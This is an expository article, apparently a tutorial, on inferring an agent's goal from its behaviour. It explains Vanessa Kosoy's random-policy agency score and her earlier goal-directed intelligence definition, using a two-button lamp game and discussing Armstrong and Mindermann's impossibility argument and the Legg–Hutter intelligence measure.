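# Scoring a goal by how far a policy beats random policies on it

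## The problem: every policy maximises some goal

People explain what humans, animals and machines do by attributing goals to them. Decision theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards) represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible course of events. An agent that pursues the goal acts to make that number large on average. The reverse task, inferring a goal from behaviour, is called inverse reinforcement learning in machine learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

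Inferring a goal from behaviour has a basic defect, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, if only the one that rewards behaving in exactly that way. To avoid this, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed scoring a candidate goal by how rarely a random policy does at least as well on it as the observed policy, then subtracting the length of the goal's shortest description.

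### A game with a lamp and two buttons

Suppose an agent plays a game of two rounds. In each round, a lamp lights up on the left or right, and the agent then presses the left or right button. A history is the sequence of observations (lamps) and actions (presses) so far. A complete history has the form lamp, press, lamp, press, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of them. The environment is the rule that gives the probability of each next observation. In this game, left and right each have probability 1/2, whatever the history.

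A policy (π) is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every history at which the agent has to act. The game has ten such histories, two after the first lamp and eight after the second. A deterministic policy picks one button at each of the ten, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies. The copying policy is the one that always presses the button on the lit side.

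A utility function (U) gives a number to every complete history. The expected utility of a policy is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability that the policy and the environment together produce the history:

E[U | π] = Σ P(h | π) · U(h), summed over all complete histories h.

The natural goal to attribute to the copying policy is the match count, the number of presses that agree with the lamp. The copying policy can produce four complete histories, each with probability 1/4. Both presses match the lamp in all four, so its expected match count is 2. A policy that always presses left has an expected match count of 1. A policy is optimal for a utility function if no other policy has a higher expected utility, and the copying policy is optimal for the match count.

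### A goal made to fit

Any deterministic policy π has a history-indicator utility, which is 1 on histories in which every action is the one π would take and 0 on all others. For the copying policy, this utility is 1 on four of the sixteen complete histories. The copying policy always ends in one of those four, so its expected utility is 1. This is the highest possible value, so the copying policy is optimal for its own indicator.

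The proof does not depend on copying, so it works for any deterministic policy, including one that always presses left and one that follows a list of ten coin tosses. If "this agent has a goal" means only that its policy is optimal for some utility function, the statement is true of every agent with a deterministic policy and therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used a similar construction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to argue that a reward function for well-behaved agents exists. Let H be the set of histories that contain only the behaviour the user wants, and suppose the agent gets a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. If H is not empty, they argued, any optimal policy for this reward stays inside H. If H is instead the set of histories that π can produce, the agent gets its reward only while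 it has done what π would do. Leike and colleagues added that in practice it matters whether a reward model can represent such a function and learn it from a reasonable amount of data. This concern is discussed below in terms of description length.

The result also holds for policies that choose at random. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that for every policy π in every Markov decision process (an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action), some reward function makes π optimal. Under the reward function constructed in the proof, any policy that takes only actions π might take in the same state is also optimal. A deterministic π is therefore the only optimal policy, but if π chooses randomly among all available actions at every step, every policy is optimal.

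In the lamp game, sixteen of the 1,024 deterministic policies score 1 on the copying policy's indicator, so the maximiser is not strictly unique. All sixteen agree with the copying policy at the six histories it can reach. They differ only at the four histories that begin with a wrong press, which the copying policy never reaches, so the differences don't affect expected utility.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. The creature maximises expected utility for the function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does in each situation. The example comes from a dispute over coherence arguments, which hold that an agent whose choices are consistent with each other must act as if it maximised expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of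 advanced AI?* concludes that coherence alone does not make behaviour goal-directed in any sense that excludes some behaviour.

### The constant utility, and a policy that slips

An even simpler way to make a policy optimal is to use a utility that is the same number on every history. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so every policy is optimal. *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to inverse reinforcement learning, gives a reward of zero everywhere as the standard silly solution, since it is a possible answer whatever the expert did.

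Requiring a policy to be optimal for a goal can also rule out the right goal. An agent following the "slip policy" copies the lamp, except that if the first lamp was left and it pressed left, it presses left again even when the second lamp is right. Most observers would say that the agent is trying to match the lamp and makes a mistake. But the slip occurs with probability 1/4 and loses one match, so the expected match count is 1.75, below the attainable 2. The slip policy is therefore not optimal for the match count, although it is optimal for its own indicator and for the constant.

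| Policy | Match count | Indicator of the copying policy | Indicator of the slip policy | Constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Slip | 1.75 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Always left | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Coin toss at each press | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

One early remedy was to look for the reward function under which the observed policy most outperforms other policies, as the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning did (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). This rules out the constant, under which all policies score the same, but not the indicator. If we halve the match count so that both functions run from 0 to 1, the copying policy beats the best policy that behaves differently somewhere by 1/8 on the match count and 1/4 on the indicator. A search for the largest gap therefore selects the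 indicator over the match count, unless someone has left the indicator off the list of candidates.

We could also forbid utility functions that refer to the agent's own actions. In the lamp game, that would leave only functions of the lamps, which no press can affect. The rule would exclude the match count as well as the indicator.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

The indicator looks contrived because stating it requires stating the whole policy. Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, makes this precise. The description length K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine (a computer that can run any program).

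In a ten-round lamp game, the agent may have to act at 699,050 different histories, so a table with one bit for each history describes any deterministic policy. A one-line program is enough to describe the copying policy, but most policies have no description much shorter than the table. There are 2^699,050 policies and fewer than 2^699,040 programs shorter than 699,040 bits, so fewer than one policy in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than its table. The match count is as easy to state as the copying policy. The indicator for a policy π takes about as many bits to describe as π does, because a short wrapper turns a program for π into a program for the indicator, and another short wrapper recovers from the indicator what π does at every history it can reach.

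The choice of machine changes description lengths by at most a constant. If a 400-bit program lets machine B run the programs of machine A, and another of the same length does the reverse, then no description length differs by more than 400 bits between the two. A goal that takes 300 bits on A takes at most 700 on B. A goal that is more than 800 bits shorter than another on A is therefore also shorter on B, but a 50-bit difference may be reversed. The constant has no upper limit. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could design a language in which the string "0" encodes any answer one prefers, and that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

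Turning program lengths into probabilities requires a prefix code, a set of programs in which none is the beginning of another, so that the machine knows where each program ends. The words 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code. If each word of length ℓ has weight 2^−ℓ, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. The Kraft inequality states that the weights in any prefix code add up to at most 1. This is true because 2^−ℓ is the probability that an endless sequence of fair coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, begins with a given word of length ℓ. The sequence cannot begin with two different words of the code, because one of them would then be the beginning of the other. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, and their probabilities add up to at most 1. Without the prefix condition the inequality can fail. For example, the words 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11 have a total weight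 of 2.

Every object has its own shortest program, so with a prefix code the weights 2^−K(x) over all objects x also add up to at most 1. Using these weights as probabilities gives the simplicity prior, which assigns a 20-bit goal 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit goal. Because the total is at most 1 and each goal of 20 bits or fewer has a weight of at least 2^−20, there are at most 2²⁰ such goals, about a million.

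### Why a preference for simple goals is not enough

A simplicity prior applied to goals alone gives a useless result. Every policy is optimal for a constant utility function, which is the shortest such function or close to it. The slip policy is not optimal for the match count, so the match count is not a candidate for its goal.

The obvious fix is to describe the agent's mistakes as well as its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann do this with two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each state and action. p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. In the lamp game, the state is the history so far, and the intended pair for the slip policy is the match count and a planner that maximises correctly except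 in one situation.

Compatibility by itself places no limit on R. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that returns π when given it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether the simplicity prior over pairs picks out the intended one. Three degenerate pairs stand in its way:

- the indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward, together with a reward of zero everywhere
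- the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with the reward that is 1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other (the indicator again, paid out step by step)
- the anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with the negative of that reward.

All three pairs are compatible with π, and they are short if π is. A program can produce π from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, which adds only a few bits. A program can then turn π into any of the degenerate pairs with a few more. If the intended pair takes 5,000 bits and the two conversions together take 30, no degenerate pair takes more than 5,030. In a language where these conversions are short, the length of each degenerate pair is within a small constant of the shortest compatible pair's length.

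A similar step reverses the sign of the goal. If (p, R) is compatible with π, so is the pair of −R and a planner that negates its reward before planning. The two pairs differ in length by a constant, so by this measure an agent that wants matches and makes one mistake is about as simple as an agent that wants mismatches and is nearly always wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the ambiguity with a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that his hand is probably weak, or she may want to flatter him with a win and judge from his confidence that his hand is strong. Her call fits both rewards, even though each is the exact negative of the other.

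A constant of 30 bits is small beside 5,000, but under the simplicity prior it amounts to odds of about a billion to one. If the intended pair were the shortest, the prior could still favour it heavily. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the intended pair to be well above the minimum length, which they conjecture and support with qualitative evidence about people. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from a social security number shifted what participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already contains the prices people pay, but the intended pair must also state which part of each price is preference and which part is bias. Those judgements vary between cultures, between individuals, and in one person from one occasion to the next, so specifying them takes bits beyond those needed for π. The argument is plausible for human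 beings, but it has little force in the lamp game, where "match the lamp, with one slip" is about as long as the slip policy itself, and which of the two is shorter depends on the choice of machine.

The greedy planner seems wasteful because it has to run π once for every action it compares, so Armstrong and Mindermann also considered penalising computing time. They point out that a planner can instead read the reward function's source code, recognise the wrapper, and run π once, so that the degenerate pair takes hardly longer than π. They also argue that requiring the planner and reward to have comparable complexity would not rule out degenerate pairs, because one can use one such pair on half of the states and another on the rest. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions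 cannot be inferred from behaviour.

Kosoy disputed that conclusion from 2020 onwards, because the simplicity prior over pairs ignores how hard a goal is to achieve. All 1,024 deterministic policies in the lamp game reach the maximum of the constant utility, while only 16 reach an expected match count of 2. Maximising the constant therefore achieves nothing, but a penalty on length still favours it. A better criterion needs to give a goal credit for how hard it is to do as well on it as the observed policy did, and weigh that credit against the length of the goal's description. The constant would then earn no credit. The match count could earn some even if the observed policy were the slip policy, which is not optimal for it, because few policies reach the slip policy's score of 1.75. The indicator is harder to rule out, because in this game it is exactly as hard to maximise as the match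 count.

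## The first version: comparison with the simplest policy that does as well (2020)

The idea of giving a goal credit for how hard it is to achieve predates Kosoy's proposal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, used it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) to measure how strongly a process steers the world towards what it prefers. Optimisation power, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reaching the second best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good and −log₂(2/8) = 2. If some outcomes are more likely than others by default, the default probability of doing at least as well replaces the fraction.

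Goals made to fit the outcome are a problem here too. Suppose someone tosses a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string. A mind that wanted exactly that string would have hit one outcome in 2³⁰, which is 30 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky answered that attributing a goal has to shorten the total message, meaning the goal plus whatever it leaves unexplained. Specifying that string as the goal takes about 30 bits, so the message gets no shorter. If a coin always lands heads, there is also no need to say it wants to, because "it always lands heads" is enough.

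Yudkowsky also suggested applying the measure to plans, by asking how unlikely a random plan would be to have an expected utility at least as high. A policy is a plan in this sense, and Kosoy's first definition is close to that suggestion.

### The definition

In May 2020, Kosoy defined what she called the goal-directed intelligence of a policy. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ with

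E_ζ[U | π′] ≥ E_ζ[U | π]

also satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ0||ζ) + C(U) + g.

Here C is a measure of complexity, and D_KL(ζ0||ζ) measures how far the prior ζ diverges from ζ0. The largest g that a given prior and goal support is the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π, minus the complexity of the goal and the divergence of the prior. If the simplest such policy has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the goal has a complexity of 300 bits and the divergence is 50 bits, then g is 650 bits. The intelligence of π is the largest g that any prior and goal support. This version already subtracts the complexity of the goal, whereas Kosoy's later versions state it separately.

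g is at most C(π) − C(U) − D_KL(ζ0||ζ), because the observed policy π is itself one of the policies that do at least as well as π. It can be much lower. If π takes 5,000 bits because it has many pointless quirks, but a 1,000-bit policy does as well, g is still 650. If no finite machine does as well as π, g is infinite, and Kosoy calls π "perfectly goal-directed".

The prior ζ represents what the agent expects of the world. Formally, it is an environment, which may be a weighted mixture of many simpler ones. The definition needs it because an agent can pursue a goal competently while being wrong about its surroundings.

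The reference prior ζ0 is a mixture of all environments that a finite machine can implement, in which each program for an environment has a weight proportional to 2^−C. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If ζ0 gives weights p₁, p₂, … to some list of environments and ζ gives them weights q₁, q₂, …, the divergence is

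p₁ · log₂(p₁/q₁) + p₂ · log₂(p₂/q₂) + …

The divergence is zero if the weights are the same. For weights of 1/2 and 1/2 against 1/4 and 3/4, it is about 0.21 bits. There are many ways to split the same prior into a mixture, so Kosoy takes the smallest divergence over all of them. The divergence is infinite if ζ gives no weight to something that has positive weight in ζ0, so an agent's prior may heavily favour some environments but must not rule out any that ζ0 includes.

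### What C charges for

Kosoy represents a policy, an environment or a utility function as a machine with a finite set of internal states. At each step, a circuit takes the current state and an input and produces the next state and an output. A program on a fixed universal machine writes out the circuit. C is a weighted sum of five quantities:

- the length of the program
- the running time, measured by the size of the circuit
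- the running memory, which is the depth of the circuit or the logarithm of the number of states, whichever is larger
- the time the program takes to write the circuit
- the memory the program needs to write it.

Kosoy compares the resources needed to run a policy to those needed to use a trained algorithm, and the last two resources to those needed to train it. The weights set how much each resource counts. She gives program length a weight of 1 and allows some of the other weights to be zero.

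C uses the logarithms of the two times. A program that doesn't contain a 30-bit password can find it by trying all 2³⁰ possibilities, about a billion. A program that contains the password is 30 bits longer. The logarithm of 2³⁰ is 30, so with a weight of 1 on the logarithm, searching for the answer and storing it add about the same amount to C. If C counted the steps themselves, a search would add about a billion bits, and storing the answer would nearly always give a lower C. If C ignored time, a program could replace any stored answer with a search whenever it could check the answer.

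Kosoy pointed out that if U and ζ are fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power, with policies as the outcomes and 2^−C as their weights. One difference is that Yudkowsky's measure adds up the weights of all outcomes that are at least as good, while the 2020 definition uses only the weight of the simplest such policy. If 1,024 policies of 20 bits each do as well as π and no others do, their weights add up to 2^−10, so Yudkowsky's measure gives 10 bits and the 2020 definition gives 20. Kosoy switched to the total weight in 2022.

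### Why Kosoy charged for computation

Kosoy arrived at this definition by trying simpler ones. Requiring a policy π to be optimal for some prior and some utility function excludes no policy, because every policy is optimal for its indicator, and the prior can also hold that any deviation from π leads to disaster. Limiting the description length of the prior and utility function would help, but description length is only defined up to a constant that depends on the choice of machine, so any fixed limit would be arbitrary. A sharper requirement is that the policy be much more complex than the goal and prior together, so that attributing a goal would be an efficient way to describe the policy.

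When complexity was measured by description length alone, it seemed impossible for an optimal policy to be much more complex than its goal U and prior ζ. A program that contains U and ζ and searches for the best policy is a description of that policy, and it is only a constant longer than U and ζ combined.

Suppose an agent opens locks, and each new lock has a different 200-bit key. Checking a key takes about 1,000 steps, nobody can find a key faster than by trying all of them, and a table of keys for all possible locks would be enormous. Both "the lock is open" and "try every key until the lock opens" take about 100 bits to state. If only length counts, the agent gets no credit, because the policy is no longer than the goal.

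The complexity measure can also include the logarithm of running time, with a weight of 1. The search tries up to 2²⁰⁰ keys at about 1,000 steps each, or about 2²¹⁰ steps, so the policy's complexity is about 100 + 210 = 310 bits. The goal's complexity is 100 + log₂(1,000), or about 110 bits. If the environment is known, so that the prior adds nothing, g is about 310 − 110 = 200. It is this high because finding a key takes far more steps than recognising one. Kosoy likewise wrote that solving an optimisation problem can take far more computation than evaluating the utility function or sampling from the prior.

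The lamp game has no such difference. The copying policy is about as complex as the match count, so its g for the match count is about zero. The slip policy's g is no higher, because the copying policy beats the slip policy's expected match count of 1.75, which limits the slip policy's g to the copying policy's complexity minus the goal's. In a game this easy, the 2020 definition gives no reason to attribute any goal to either policy.

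### A version without computation costs

Kosoy later corrected her claim that the definition needs limits on computation. An unbounded version replaces C with description length K. The requirement on every policy π′ that does at least as well as π becomes

K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ0||ζ) + K(U) + g.

The reference prior ζ0 is now the Solomonoff prior, a mixture of all computable environments that gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The mixture itself is uncomputable. An agent can have ζ0 as its prior, with a divergence of zero, but the optimal policy for U and ζ0 no longer corresponds to a program that anyone could run, so the argument that every optimal policy has a short description fails.

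The best-known policy of this kind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximises expected reward under such a prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI is uncomputable, and prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to its expected reward. One way is to store what AIXI does in the first k steps and do anything after that. This works because later rewards count for less and less.

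Computable policies can therefore have a large g, even though only uncomputable ones can have an infinite g. There are finitely many policies with programs of at most 10,000 bits, and each falls short of AIXI's expected reward by some amount. If a computable policy falls short by less than any of them, every policy that does as well has a program of more than 10,000 bits, so the computable policy's g is at least 10,000 minus the length of the goal.

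The unbounded version does not help the lock-opening agent. Because the agent's world follows simple, known rules, a short search program finds the optimal policy, which limits g to about a constant. The later versions of the score have the same limit.

Kosoy also thought the two versions fit together. Raising the price of a resource should lower a policy's intelligence by at most a constant, and a policy that is perfectly goal-directed at low prices should remain so at higher ones. An agent that is very intelligent when the price of computing is low would then also be very intelligent when it is high. If C puts a price on only one resource besides length, the lowest price at which a policy counts as perfectly goal-directed could be another measure of its intelligence.

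### A reward wrapped around the policy

A commenter asked how the definition could tell goal-directed policies from others, citing the history-indicator utility constructed by Leike, Krueger and colleagues. A small wrapper turns any deterministic policy into such a utility, so every deterministic policy maximises some reward that is barely longer or harder to compute than the policy itself.

Kosoy replied that for this reward C(U) is about equal to C(π), so g is about zero. Under the definition, g is large only if the goal is much simpler than the policy, so keeping the overhead small isn't enough. If π takes 2,000 bits to describe and the wrapper takes 30, the indicator takes about 2,030, and the highest g it could support is about −30. A 300-bit goal would support a g of 1,600 if no policy shorter than 1,900 bits did as well on it as π.

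The commenter then argued that a goal could never be much shorter than the policy, because any compression of the reward function would carry over to the policy through the wrapper. Kosoy agreed about the wrapped reward but not about other rewards. The commenter is right about the indicator, which can never be much shorter than the shortest policy that behaves the same way. But the step from goal to policy is short only because the indicator already specifies which action to take. The goal "the lock is open" does not specify a key, and finding one takes up to about 2²¹⁰ steps.

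The commenter's argument does succeed when computation is not penalized and the environment has a short program. The same search program can then turn any goal into an optimal policy with only a constant number of extra bits. This problem led Kosoy to penalize computation.

Kosoy's reply also needs a qualification. C(U) roughly equals C(π) if the program for the indicator has to run π, but a faster program may compute the same function. If each lock has exactly one key and the agent always enters it, then "the agent enters the key that π would enter" is true exactly when the lock opens. Checking this takes about 1,000 steps, so C(U) is about 110 bits, which gives a g of about 200. This is harmless because the indicator and the intended goal are the same function here. Under the 2020 definition, the indicator gets credit only where checking π's actions takes less computation than producing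 them.

### The Legg–Hutter measure and the choice of prior

Kosoy contrasted her definition with the best-known formal measure of machine intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. In the notation of Leike and Hutter, the intelligence of a policy is

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν · V_ν(π), summed over all computable environments ν,

where V_ν(π) is the policy's expected discounted reward in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w_ν is the weight of the environment, for instance 2^−K(ν). The reward arrives as part of each observation. The measure therefore shows how well a policy collects rewards across many environments, and it doesn't involve inferring a goal.

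AIXI has the highest possible score, but only if the score and AIXI use the same universal machine. Leike and Hutter took an arbitrary computable policy π and constructed a "hell" environment, which behaves normally as long as the agent follows π and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. They then mixed this environment with an ordinary universal prior, giving it most of the weight. The result is still a universal prior, but an AIXI that uses it will follow π as long as its expected reward from doing so is more than tiny. Its score on an ordinary machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the score uses the right machine.

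Kosoy claimed that changing the machine changes goal-directed intelligence by at most a constant, and never changes which policies are perfectly goal-directed in the unbounded sense. This is useful when g is infinite, but less so for a single policy of 2,000 bits, because one can choose a machine for which the constant is larger than 2,000.

The hell environment is also a problem for Kosoy's own definition. She wrote that nobody could cheat by encoding the policy in the prior or the utility function. The wrapper exchange supports this for the utility function, but the divergence D_KL(ζ0||ζ) does not rule out cheating through the prior.

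To see why, suppose the ten-round lamp game also has a red light that the agent can see, and the goal is to keep that light off. Let π be a list of coin tosses, one for each history. π can reach 2,046 histories, and a typical list of 2,046 tosses has no description much shorter than itself. The prior gives weight 4,095/4,096 to an environment where the lamps are random and the red light comes on at the first press that π would not make. It gives the remaining 1/4,096 to ζ0.

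The penalty for this prior is at most log₂(4,096) = 12 bits, because it gives everything in ζ0 at least 1/4,096 of its original weight. Under this prior, a policy does as well as π only if it deviates from π with probability at most 1/4,095. Each sequence of lamps has probability 1/1,024, so such a policy must favour π's press at all 2,046 histories, and therefore takes about 2,000 bits to describe. Since the goal has a short description, a list of coin tosses gets a g of nearly 2,000.

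The divergence increases with the weight the prior takes away from ζ0's environments, but not with the complexity of what it adds. Leike and Hutter found a similar asymmetry when they compared the machine behind the hell prior with an ordinary one. Their bound on the overhead of running the hell machine on the ordinary machine includes K(π). In the other direction, the bound depends only on how much weight the ordinary prior keeps.

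This also affects Kosoy's conjecture that chance is unlikely to produce intelligence. She conjectured that the average g of a randomly drawn deterministic policy is at most proportional to the complexity of the random procedure that draws it. Tossing a coin for every press is a very simple procedure, yet with the red-light prior, the policies it produces average a g of nearly 2,000 in ten rounds, and this roughly doubles with each additional round. The conjecture therefore needs a stricter penalty for the prior. If the environment is known and fixed, g can't be inflated this way.

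### Do intelligent agents have well-defined goals?

The 2020 definition scores a policy by the best pair of prior and goal, but several pairs might score well for the same policy. Kosoy conjectured that for sufficiently intelligent agents the choice between them makes little difference. More precisely, she conjectured that for any goal U and prior ζ of finite complexity, and any small tolerance ε, there is a threshold g with the following property. If a policy has an intelligence of at least g with respect to both (U, ζ) and another pair (U′, ζ′), then an optimal policy for (U′, ζ′) loses at most ε of the expected utility that an optimal policy for (U, ζ) would achieve on U. She presented this against Armstrong's thesis that one cannot deduce preferences from behaviour alone.

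Part of the conjecture is easy to support. Finite machines can approximate an optimal policy for U and ζ as closely as one likes, so some finite machine comes within ε of the optimum. Any policy that does worse than this machine has a g no larger than the machine's complexity. If the observed policy's g is larger than that, the policy must be within ε of the optimum for U. It remains to be shown that fully optimising U′ would not lead an agent far from U if the agent is nearly optimal for U and also intelligent with respect to U′.

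A second objection in the discussion was that even a proof would not refute the impossibility result. Two different utility functions, such as the match count and twice the match count, can have the same optimal policy, and then no behaviour can show which of them the agent has. The objector added that this was a basic and well-known result in decision theory and economics rather than Armstrong's own thesis.

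Kosoy answered that the purpose was to produce behaviour that optimises U, not necessarily to identify U. If the observed policy is already optimal, copying it is enough. Learning the goal is useful when the agent does as well as possible with limited computing power and the system observing it has more. Once that system had learned an equivalent goal, it could pursue it better than the agent can, and it would not matter whether it had found the match count or twice the match count. In the same reply, Kosoy said she thought her formal statement of the conjecture was false, although another version might work. She proposed a different uniqueness conjecture in 2023.

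## The random-policy score (2022)

Kosoy's next version still compares the observed policy with the policies that do at least as well, but it uses their total probability instead of the complexity of the simplest one. The formula appears in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an article by Kosoy and Alex Appel that Kosoy discussed in an AXRP podcast interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). In 2022 she also made the score part of an AI alignment plan called PreDCA, where it is used to identify agents and their goals.

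### The formula

The score needs a baseline distribution ξ, which gives each policy a probability. The agency of a policy π toward a utility function U, in bits, is

g(π|U) = −log₂ Pr( E[U | π′] ≥ E[U | π] ), for a random policy π′ from ξ.

The probability inside the logarithm is the tail mass, the chance that a random policy does at least as well on U as the observed policy π. All expected utilities use the same environment, or the same prior over environments. If 10% of random policies do at least as well as π, g is −log₂(0.1), or about 3.3 bits. If 1% do, g is about 6.6 bits, and each halving of the tail mass adds one bit.

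In the two-round lamp game, suppose ξ gives each of the 1,024 deterministic policies the same probability. Sixteen of them have an expected match count of 2, the same as the copying policy. Another 64 make exactly one mistake, at one of the four second-round histories they can reach, and score 1.75, the same as the slip policy. The rest score lower, so the slip policy's tail mass is 80/1,024.

| Policy | Expected match count | Policies that do at least as well | g for the match count |
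|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2 | 16 | 6 bits |
| Slip | 1.75 | 80 | 3.7 bits |
| Always left | 1 | 624 | 0.7 bits |
| Always the unlit side | 0 | 1,024 | 0 bits |

The slip policy now gets credit for the match count, even though it is not optimal for that count. The 2020 definition gave the slip policy no credit because the copying policy is so simple.

g is never negative, and it also has an upper limit. The observed policy does at least as well as itself, so the tail mass is at least ξ(π), the probability that the baseline gives to π. Therefore g(π|U) is at most −log₂ ξ(π), whatever the goal. With a uniform baseline over 1,024 policies, this limit is 10 bits. No deterministic policy in the lamp game actually gets more than 6, because each one shares its behaviour with fifteen others that differ only at histories they never reach.

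Kosoy and Appel wrote the formula for a program G rather than a policy, and for a loss function L, which the agent tries to make small:

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr( L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(⌜G⌝, G\*, ζ) ), for a random policy π from ξ.

Here ζ is the prior, ⌜G⌝ is the program's source code, G\* is the policy the program follows, and L_pol is a policy's expected loss under the prior. The source code appears because some goals refer to the agent itself. For example, "maximise my happiness" has no definite meaning until we know which program "my" refers to, whereas "maximise Alice's happiness" means the same for every agent.

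The inequality has to change direction when U replaces L, because a good policy has low loss but high utility. In 2022, someone rewrote the score in terms of utilities but left the sign as ≤ in one formula. A reader pointed out that a competent agent does better than most random policies, so the probability in that formula would be close to 1 and the agent's real goal would get almost no credit. The author confirmed that the mistake came from switching between losses and utilities.

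### Ties, rescaling and reversed goals

The comparison must use ≥ rather than >. Under a constant utility function, every policy ties, so the tail mass is 1 and g is 0. With >, no policy would do better than π, so the tail mass would be 0, g would be infinite, and the constant function would be an excellent explanation of any behaviour. Every other goal for which π is optimal would also get an infinite g, however easy it was to achieve. Counting ties also limits g for easy goals. Suppose a goal has utility 1 when the first press is left and 0 otherwise. A policy does as well as the always-left policy only if it presses left whichever lamp comes first. A quarter of the policies in a uniform baseline do this, which gives the always-left policy two bits.

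g depends only on how the policies rank, so it stays the same if we multiply the utility function by a positive number or add a constant to it. For example, the match count and twice the match count give the same g for every policy. As a critic of the 2020 definition objected, behaviour cannot distinguish these two goals. Whatever the behaviour, the one with the shorter description gets the better score.

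Other transformations can change the ranking, even if they keep all histories in the same order. For example, one policy matches the first lamp and presses the unlit side in the second round, so it always gets exactly one match. The always-left policy gets zero, one or two matches with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both policies have an expected match count of 1. If we square the match count, the expected value stays at 1 for the first policy but rises to 1.5 for the always-left policy.

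Reversing the sign of a goal changes g a lot. The copying policy gets 6 bits for the match count and 0 bits for its negative, since every policy produces at least as many mismatches as it does. The slip policy gets 3.7 bits for the match count and about 0.02 for its negative. This answers one part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which relied on a reward and its negative being about equally long once a planner is free to negate its reward. Kosoy's score has no planner to choose, and a policy gets a high score for a goal only by doing well on it. The score is therefore almost zero if we explain an agent as wanting mismatches and nearly always failing to produce them.

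### The net score and the posterior

To rank candidate goals, Kosoy weighs g against the description length K(U). The net score of a goal is

g(π|U) − K(U).

The same rule can be written as a posterior, meaning a probability for each goal once the policy is known:

Pr(U | π) is proportional to 2^−K(U) / (tail mass of π on U).

The numerator is the simplicity prior from the first section. The tail mass is 2^−g(π|U), so the right-hand side equals 2^(g(π|U) − K(U)), which is 2 to the power of the net score. A higher net score therefore always means a higher posterior, and a lead of 3 bits makes one goal 2³ = 8 times as probable as another. These weights can be normalized into probabilities only if their sum is finite. The sum is at most 1/ξ(π), because each tail mass is at least ξ(π) and the prior weights add up to at most 1. The posterior therefore exists whenever the baseline gives the observed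 policy a positive probability.

The constant is a useful baseline because it has g = 0, so its net score is −K(U), a small negative number. In the two-round lamp game, the match count explains the copying policy better than the constant does only if its description is less than 6 bits longer. That is unlikely on any ordinary machine, so two rounds are too few to show that an agent has a goal.

Ten rounds are enough. The copying policy can reach 2,046 histories at which it has to press a button, and another policy does as well only if it presses the lit side at every history it reaches. A policy drawn from a uniform baseline does this with probability 2^−2,046, so g is 2,046 bits. If the match count takes 300 bits to describe and the constant takes 20, the match count has a net score of 1,746 and the constant has a net score of −20.

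The posterior has a Bayesian reading. Suppose we draw a goal U from the simplicity prior, set a pass mark, and draw policies from ξ until one reaches the mark on U. If π passes, the probability that this produces π is ξ(π) divided by the probability of passing. This is largest when the pass mark equals what π achieves, and the probability of passing is then the tail mass. ξ(π) is the same for all goals, so it cancels out, leaving Kosoy's formula. The weakness of this reading is that an observer wouldn't know the pass mark in advance, whereas the formula sets it separately for each goal, at the level that makes the observed policy most probable. The results are therefore better used for ranking goals than as exact odds.

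### Why the penalty is K(U)

A short calculation shows that the description length and the count of unlikely successes are on the same scale, and that subtracting the description length corrects for having searched through many goals.

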